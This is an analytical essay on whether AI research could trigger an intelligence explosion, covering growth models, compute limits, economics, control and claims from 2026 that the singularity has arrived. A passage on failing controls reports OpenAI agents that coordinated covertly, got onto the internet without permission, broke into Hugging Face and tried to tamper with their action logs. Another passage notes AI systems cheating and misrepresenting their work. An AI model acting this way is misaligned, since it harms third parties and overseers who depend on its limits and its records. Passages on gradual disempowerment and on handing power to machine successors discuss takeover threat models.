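Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times close to zero. An AI system can redesign some of the code around itself in seconds, but that code is a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out unless the rest improved too. A better way of training a model takes months to develop and use, and a new technology for printing chips can take decades.

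If generation times reach a floor, and each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, the growth rate stops rising. Ord therefore expects an explosion to have several phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate.
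4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

If every round in the third phase doubles capability, and the rounds shrink from a year to a month, annual growth could rise from twofold to 4,096-fold.

Several things could limit how capable AI eventually becomes. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Progress might stop well before those limits because silicon chips or neural networks could not be improved further, or because the training data lacked skills that nobody had written down. Ord warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level of capability, or would produce something close to omniscient.

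The limit on software could still be very high. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and two colleagues estimate that software improvements could make a fixed stock of computers about ten trillion times as productive. They also describe slower feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and then builds the factories that make them. Those loops could cause an intelligence explosion even if software improvements alone did not.

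Ord also points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, could be dangerous.

### Which scale to use

Progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. The choice of scale matters less to whether progress reaches infinity, because if a quantity grows without limit as a certain date approaches, so does its logarithm.

But some measures of progress can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a machine makes a mistake every ten hours on average, and engineers improve it until it makes one every thousand hours, then every million. When it stops making mistakes altogether, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%.

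Ord applies this to the "time horizon", a popular measure of AI progress from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be uncreative or slow to learn, so a time horizon that rose sharply would be weak evidence of an unlimited rise in intelligence.

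### Estimates from past research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest review of the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible, though the evidence is preliminary.

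Eth and Davidson first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and a model uses roughly half a million on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. But they also mention that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's.

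For the returns to research effort, Chan and colleagues rely on *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of research papers with growth in software efficiency in three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error). Their central estimates of the returns run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two fields begin well below 1.

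Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the returns are about 1.39. (The exponent r is also 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1.) The growth rate of A then rises in line with A^0.39. Each doubling of A makes growth 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. Nine doublings then take

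4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By that time progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth takes about five weeks.

This calculation leaves out any immediate jump in speed when millions of AI researchers start work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models that jump separately. If the jump cut the first doubling to a month and a half, every later doubling would also take a third as long.

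However, the ninth doubling in the original calculation takes only 15 days, and the formula reaches infinity two months later. Training a leading model can now take three months or more, so Ord's argument about generation times applies well before the tenfold speed-up arrives, unless developers find ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

The λ value of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill regard exponents above 1 as unrealistic, but hope that the data constrain the ratio λ/β better than either number alone. If λ were 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months with the ratio still at 1.39, but there would be no acceleration with β still at 1.01.

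Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Language models use ideas from computer vision, for example, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. The past data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some apparent gains from research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

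### Computers, data and time

The most serious objection to the estimates above, which Ho and Whitfill raise themselves, is that AI systems doing research need computers for experiments as well as for running themselves. They estimate from OpenAI's budget that computing makes up about two-thirds of the cost of research. If that share reflects how much computing contributes to research, and the stock of computers is fixed, only the remaining third of the research input can grow. All the estimates of returns fall by a factor of three, to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

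They also estimated the returns from OpenAI's own growth since late 2022. Computing for research grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. The returns are the logarithm of the efficiency growth divided by the weighted average of the logarithms of computing and staff growth, with two-thirds of the weight on computing. This gives 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96, which is slightly below the threshold even before the reduction for fixed computing.

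A harsher model puts an absolute ceiling on the speed of progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a standard formula from economics. With equal weights for the two inputs, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of progress, K is computing, L is labour, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. Take ρ = −0.2 and keep K at 1. Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast. No amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast.

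So a shortage of computers could stop progress from accelerating but still leave it much faster than today. At the ceiling in this example, progress that now takes a year would take less than two weeks.

The available data do not show how well labour can replace computing. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that the two were substitutes if researchers could use experiments of any size, but strong complements if experiments had to grow along with the largest models. In the second case, a software explosion is impossible. The prospect of one therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can reveal what will work at full scale. Researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think AI might improve those predictions.

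A shortage of data could hold back some abilities more than others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a system can change some code, run it and check whether the result improved. In biology, a system might have to wait for an experiment with living cells.

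There is less evidence about tasks that resist automation. Davidson and three economists show in a theoretical paper that progress could still explode if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough in both software and hardware, but nobody has measured which tasks will remain or how much they matter. The evidence on training time is also thin. Developers could keep improving one model instead of starting again, or use more efficient methods to shorten each run, but nobody knows how much time either would save.

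### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks diminishing returns will outweigh the gains from AI improving itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's newsletter, he estimated that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to become fully able to improve itself eventually, but doubts that this would cause an explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

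His evidence includes figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that were the whole relationship between AI labour and progress, λ would be about 0.1, and doubling the AI workforce would speed up research by 7%.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments in which many AI agents work together. Larger teams got through a list of problems faster, but gained much less on problems too hard for a single agent. On those problems, each tenfold increase in agents typically brought a small gain, no larger than the last. He objects in particular to the assumption by Chan and colleagues that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast.

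The next table shows how much the results depend on that number. It uses the same model, with β at 1.01, and varies only the contribution of extra AI researchers.

| Assumption about AI labour | λ | Speed after doubling the workforce | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates | 1.40 | 2.6 times | 1.39 |
| Progress in proportion to labour | 1.00 | 2 times | 0.99 |
| First row, with labour as one-third of research input | 0.47 | 1.4 times | 0.46 |
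| OpenAI's experiments and tokens | 0.10 | 1.07 times | 0.10 |

The shortage of computers alone leaves the feedback loop at about half the strength needed for AI research to keep speeding itself up. The loop would have only a fifth or a tenth of the needed strength only if extra AI researchers also contributed far less than extra human researchers have in the past.

OpenAI's figures do not establish that. The number of experiments depends on how many computers the company has, so it might have risen slowly even if the AI systems were excellent researchers. AI could also have helped people choose better experiments, which a count would miss. Tests of large teams show what more copies of today's models can do, whereas each new generation of AI researchers would also be more capable than the last. Naam calls his figure tentative and says it should change with the data.

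Other sceptics also expect growing friction. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that adding more agents and computers brings more repetition and waste. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good. Both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and in both a machine can often check its own answers. This is a good reason to expect AI to become excellent at AI research, but it doesn't show how quickly AI would use up the ideas it has the computing power to test.

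### What would settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead of more statistics about the past. A company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare what they discover. It could take algorithms found in small training runs and test them in much larger ones. It could also keep the training data the same while changing the algorithms, to see how much "software progress" comes from better data.

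Companies could supply other figures from their ordinary records. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, which would allow much better estimates of the returns. Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times, for both a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows. A useful test of Naam's objection would be to give teams of ten, a hundred and a thousand AI agents the same real research problems and the same computers for experiments.

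Faster progress alone will not settle whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Critics replied that the company's spending on computers had grown even faster than its models' abilities, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but computers used for experiments also affect the pace of progress. Separating the effect of AI from that of more computers requires detailed spending figures, which companies mostly keep private.

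The largest experiments would need as many computers as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will continue, because the returns may change later. Rough measurements might still be enough if the returns were 0.3 or 3. If they are close to 1, small errors would change a forecast of acceleration into one of decline, or the reverse.

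## Whether the rest of the world would speed up, and whether people would direct it

Even an AI system that doubled its ability every month could not get a drug through its trials or build a power station by thinking alone. For human-paced change to end, laboratories, factories, laws and habits would have to speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of technology to speed up, and they have tried to calculate how much extra research that would take.

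### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would make ten years bring as much new technology as a hundred years do now. They use the same equation as the models of AI research:

growth rate of A = δR^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology as a whole and R is the world's total research effort. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following Bloom, Jones and colleagues. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Making it improve ten times as fast for a decade takes three steps:

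1. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so a tenfold speed-up needs 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times the effort.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is a further 29-fold rise.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 620.

If effort rises smoothly, without the initial jump, it has to double roughly every year, which comes to a thousandfold increase over the decade.

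AI could supply far more than that. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of computers for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. That number would double every 11 weeks, while human research doubles every 18 years, so it would grow about 80 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse say 600 times faster because they compare percentage growth rates instead of doubling times.

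Their cautious scenario begins when AI does as much research as all human researchers together, and assumes that AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year. That effort would still rise ten-millionfold in a decade, producing roughly three hundred years of progress in their model. Even if the need for physical experiments raised the required increase to ten-thousandfold, the projected increase would be a thousand times larger than necessary.

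This margin depends on extra researchers staying useful however many there are. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable case, in which more and more of the work consists of waiting for experiments that have to happen one after another. The pace of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. If effort grows fivefold a year, progress reaches that pace only at the end of the decade, and the whole decade brings only about 70 years of progress, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

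MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments, and could replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine advanced slowly. That is true, but change would then still be human-paced for patients waiting for a cure.

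MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industry to speed up too once robots can build factories and more robots. Solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, so prices fell about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots got cheaper in the same way, they think industrial output might eventually double every few years, or even every few months. People would have to build the first robots, so growth would start fairly gradually.

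### Models of explosive growth

Economists usually ask about output instead of inventions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak. At 30% a year the economy doubles in 2.6 years, while at 3% it takes 23.

In their main model, AI can do any job. Output is

Y = A × K^b

where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and b measures how far output rises when K does. If b is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Some of that output pays for research, which raises A. For the economy as a whole, the returns to research effort are only about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1 that AI research would need to keep speeding itself up. But here the machines contribute as well, so growth accelerates whenever b + 0.32 exceeds 1, which means whenever b is above 0.68.

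Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens without any new technology. They estimate that computers as powerful as a human brain cost about $15,000 a year to run. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If a brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, then by the same formula the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast, which is impossible. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, though, so a tenfold gap would close in about eight years.

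The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies to this work that such models are too sensitive to a threshold, because growth goes to infinity just above it and fades just below it. The paper also predicts that the returns to research will drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. The threshold is a weakness, since nobody has measured b for an economy run by machines. Still, if b is close to 1, as Erdil and Besiroglu think, the returns to research could fall a long way before growth stopped accelerating.

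### Why the slowest input matters

Thorstad's limit on how far an algorithm can speed up also applies to whole projects. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with nine years of design and analysis and one year of waiting to see how patients respond. If AI makes the design and analysis a thousand times faster, that work takes a little over three days, and the whole project takes just over a year, about ten times faster than before. If the waiting had taken six of the ten years, speeding up the other work could never make the project more than 1.7 times faster.

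The economist William Baumol noticed a similar effect across whole economies. When some goods get cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever remains expensive to produce. Televisions have become cheap, for example, while child care has become more expensive. The economist Charles Jones, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, says growth is determined by "what is essential and yet hard to improve." Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed that this effect can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates nearly all research.

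How much it holds output back depends on whether people can make do with more of the cheap things. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this. If AI can do everything except a fraction f of tasks, and does the rest in unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks left to people | No substitution (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
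|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

The drug project belongs in the "no substitution" column because analysis cannot substitute for the patients' response. In an economy, by contrast, when AI takes over nine-tenths of tasks, the people who did them can move to the remaining tenth, which raises output tenfold. If σ is one half, cheap automated goods also partly replace the scarce ones, which raises output tenfold again. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between machines and labour in the United States, but nobody knows whether they apply to tasks in an automated economy.

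So a slow input can leave plenty of room for growth, but the formula does not show how long the rise would take. A hundredfold rise spread evenly over 40 years is about 12% a year, which is a little faster than China's growth during its long boom but would not count as explosive. Growth would average 30% a year only if the same rise took less than 18 years.

People have built on only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think land and energy probably leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

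### The "normal technology" view

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the economy would adopt AI nearly that fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between new AI methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products. They argue that adoption takes decades, even though methods may improve very quickly.

Their main example is electricity, which barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and learned to organise and train workers differently. AI seemed to be following a similar path in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours on it.

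Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not train them by letting them crash.

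*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that the pace of adoption depends on the most eager users, and hospitals are among the most cautious when buying software. Doctors did not wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, and in one study 76% of them used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it.

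This is a good answer for AI research, where the developer and the user are the same company. It works less well for the rest of the economy, because clinical trials do not get shorter when doctors consult chatbots. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

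The economic figures have supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view so far. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, they note that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, agrees with them about jobs. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had looked easy to automate. But electricity also had little effect on the figures at first, so these numbers can't show how large AI's eventual effect will be.

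Narayanan has become more cautious about self-improving AI. In earlier remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he said he did not expect it to be an exception to slow adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the normal technology view holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

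### Losing control without a revolt

People might lose control of events even if no machine ever disobeyed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a sensible reason to switch to it. Together, though, these switches would remove the main reason for firms and governments to heed what people want.

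Suppose wages make up 60% of income in an economy that then grows tenfold through machines alone. If total wages stay the same, they fall to 6% of income. The state can then fund itself by taxing machines, as some governments do with oil, and a general strike threatens it less. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws that might have protected those workers.

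MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even dictators now need supporters who could desert them, which an automated army could not do. They also worry that people would have too little time to think. If technology moved ten times faster while people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times its speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

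Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, and more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They favour controls such as audits, automatic cut-outs, and giving each system only the access it needs. They oppose having a person approve every decision, because that person would soon approve them without checking. They think market forces will encourage such controls, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

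Such controls can fail even at a leading company. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

The market argument also does not address Kulveit's point. A company has good reason to make its AI obey the company, but that does not give everyone else a say. Voters could still tax the owners, give every citizen a share in the machines, or use AI advisers to spot the danger early, but they would have to act while their work still gave them influence. The slowest-input argument also applies here, because people who do the one essential job that machines can't do will be hard to ignore. The bottlenecks that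 would slow growth would therefore also protect human bargaining power for as long as they lasted.

### Handing over on purpose

Some writers think people should accept machine successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and he thought people should help them until humans had nothing more to contribute, then step aside. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. In his view, humanity has no single government that could prevent it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the most power. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see such beings as their offspring and take pride in them.

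Even if Sutton's forecast is right, the result might not be good. Parents usually hope their children will outdo them, but they don't expect to lose their home and their vote as a result. Comparing the machines to children also assumes that the machines' lives would be good enough to justify handing them the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nobody yet knows what makes a being conscious, so people might irreversibly hand everything over to machines that experience nothing.

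In *AI #197* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he and many others oppose a handover to AI, but that strong forces would push towards one and every known alternative looks worse once a superintelligence exists. He concludes that without a good plan for even a well-behaved superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

### Whether anyone can slow it down

Vinge thought competition ruled out stopping. Anthropic has since provided a small test of this. On 30 November 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous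 capabilities by a median of two to three days. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acted unilaterally, so its rivals remained free to carry on.

This supports Vinge's doubts about one company acting alone, but it is little evidence about a limit that applied to everyone. A single pause delays what follows by at most its own length, while a cap on growth adds more delay the longer it lasts. At 25-fold growth a year, AI research effort would rise ten-thousandfold in less than three years. If governments could hold growth to one doubling a year, the same rise would take more than 13 years.

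Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could do much to enforce limits on AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They think restrictions might keep a dangerous ability out of general use for only a few months, and would rather spend the effort on making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to attack. But their estimate is of how soon others would catch up with the leaders, and limiting the leaders might also slow the followers, who learn a great deal from them.

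For now, the largest training runs need so many computers that inspectors could probably find them, but finding them would get harder as methods improve. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every nine months. At that rate, a task that needs a giant data centre today would need about a thousandth as much computing in seven and a half years, so governments would have to watch more and more places. Limits on using AI may be easier to enforce than limits on training it, because products are visible. For example, officials revoked the licence of the self-driving car company Cruise, and it fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo.

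Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation will probably delay explosive growth without preventing it. They note that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s. However, England was trying to keep a technology from other countries that wanted it. An agreement to go slowly would need its members to believe they would share in the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leading country would do well to offer others a share, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. They admit that making such a promise believable would be very hard.

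## Whether the singularity has begun

During 2026, two of the AI industry's best-known leaders said the turning point had already come, whereas proposals to slow AI down assume that it is still ahead.

Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla and the AI developer xAI, said in January that "we have entered" the singularity, which he called a point of no return, like an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). He was speaking on a podcast that came out as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. In July, Sam Altman told another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). Musk agreed within days, writing in a post that "AI is already superhuman at many things" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann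 hypothesis, Musk went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026).

Musk's word alone is weak evidence. In 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful in May, when he said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" (The Decoder, 2026).

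### What would count as arrival

According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the term. He has a point, but their remarks suggest what each of them meant, and each meaning suggests a test.

| Meaning | Who used it in 2026 | What would count as arrival | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
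| Accelerating change | Altman | AI measurably improves faster than it used to | Arrived |
| Superintelligence | Musk in November | An AI system outdoes the best people in nearly all intellectual work | In some fields only |
| Intelligence explosion | University of Sydney researchers | AI systems build better successors without people, and progress keeps speeding up | Not yet |
| Point of no return | Musk in January | People can no longer stop or redirect the change | No sign of it |

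Musk's January claim is the hardest to test. OpenAI shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic chose to delay its next model, so people can still intervene. Brian Jackson, an analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. But Bostrom told Business Insider that someone falling into a black hole notices nothing special on crossing the event horizon. If the comparison holds, people could pass the point of no return without knowing it, and Musk could not have known in January that they had.

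### Faster progress

Altman's claim is much easier to satisfy. His 2025 essay had already described the singularity as a gradual process, and AI progress has clearly sped up. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability, and the best score on it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found a further acceleration at Anthropic, whose models' scores on a similar index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders could easily have missed this because, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the change is much clearer once the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

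It is less clear that progress will keep speeding up. Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to four measures of capability. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The second line starts higher and is two to three times as steep. That looks more like the effect of one good invention than of a feedback loop.

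Altman's sense of the word is also very broad. On Kurzweil's figures, computing was already getting cheaper at a faster rate from about 1950, when computers used vacuum tubes, so if faster progress is enough, the singularity had begun by then.

### How much AI research AI does

An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to take over AI research, and they have taken over a good deal of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote only a few per cent of the code it adopted before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure that is more relevant to research. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Humans still did or more closely supervised almost three-quarters of the work.

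AI could write most of the code without doing most of the research. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies each researcher's output at least doubled, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

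Staff give higher figures. In March the median answer in a poll of 130 Anthropic research employees was that AI made them about four times as productive. By the autumn, users of the best internal model put it at about twelve times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People often misjudge such gains, but the answers could be correct even though progress only doubled. Suppose staff work takes 55% of the time needed for each advance, and waiting for computers takes the rest. If the staff work went twelve times as fast, the whole process would go almost exactly twice as fast.

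People also still choose what to work on. Anthropic had a team of AI agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

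Anthropic also tested judgement by asking various models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had been about to follow an unhelpful lead. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then decided whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is useful evidence, but the percentages themselves are not, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly.

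METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs that AI might soon do so. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably getting close.

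In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a reply to Altman, business researchers Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that today's systems are the wrong kind to produce a singularity. Developers fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so the models in July's break-in learned nothing from what they did. This is a handicap, and Bostrom compares working with such a system to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. But it would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument needs machines that design better machines, and a machine can do that without changing itself. Riemer and Peter's stronger objection is that people still start every round of training.

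### What the mathematical results show

Musk's November claim rests mainly on mathematical results. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Earlier in 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved another of the most famous open problems, whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions.

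These results are strong evidence that AI can help produce ideas that the best mathematicians had failed to find. They are weaker evidence about other work, because a mathematician or a machine can check a proof without waiting for an experiment, and the goal is clear from the start. Vinge expected superhuman minds to succeed at this kind of problem. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, so the proof does not show what the model could have done alone.

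Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun wrote that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. Other users objected that the teenager has had 17 years to learn about the world, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

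The objections are fair about driving. By most writers' definitions, a superintelligence needs to excel only at intellectual work, so it could be bad at plumbing. But learning a new skill from little experience is surely part of intelligence, and people still seem to be well ahead at that.

AI's performance on ordinary office work is a bigger problem for Musk's claim. In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

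Riemer and Peter would reject the comparison because they think human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. That makes "smarter than a human" a poor test, but it is still possible to compare people and machines on each kind of intellectual work. AI is superhuman at some kinds and unreliable at many others.

### What researchers expect

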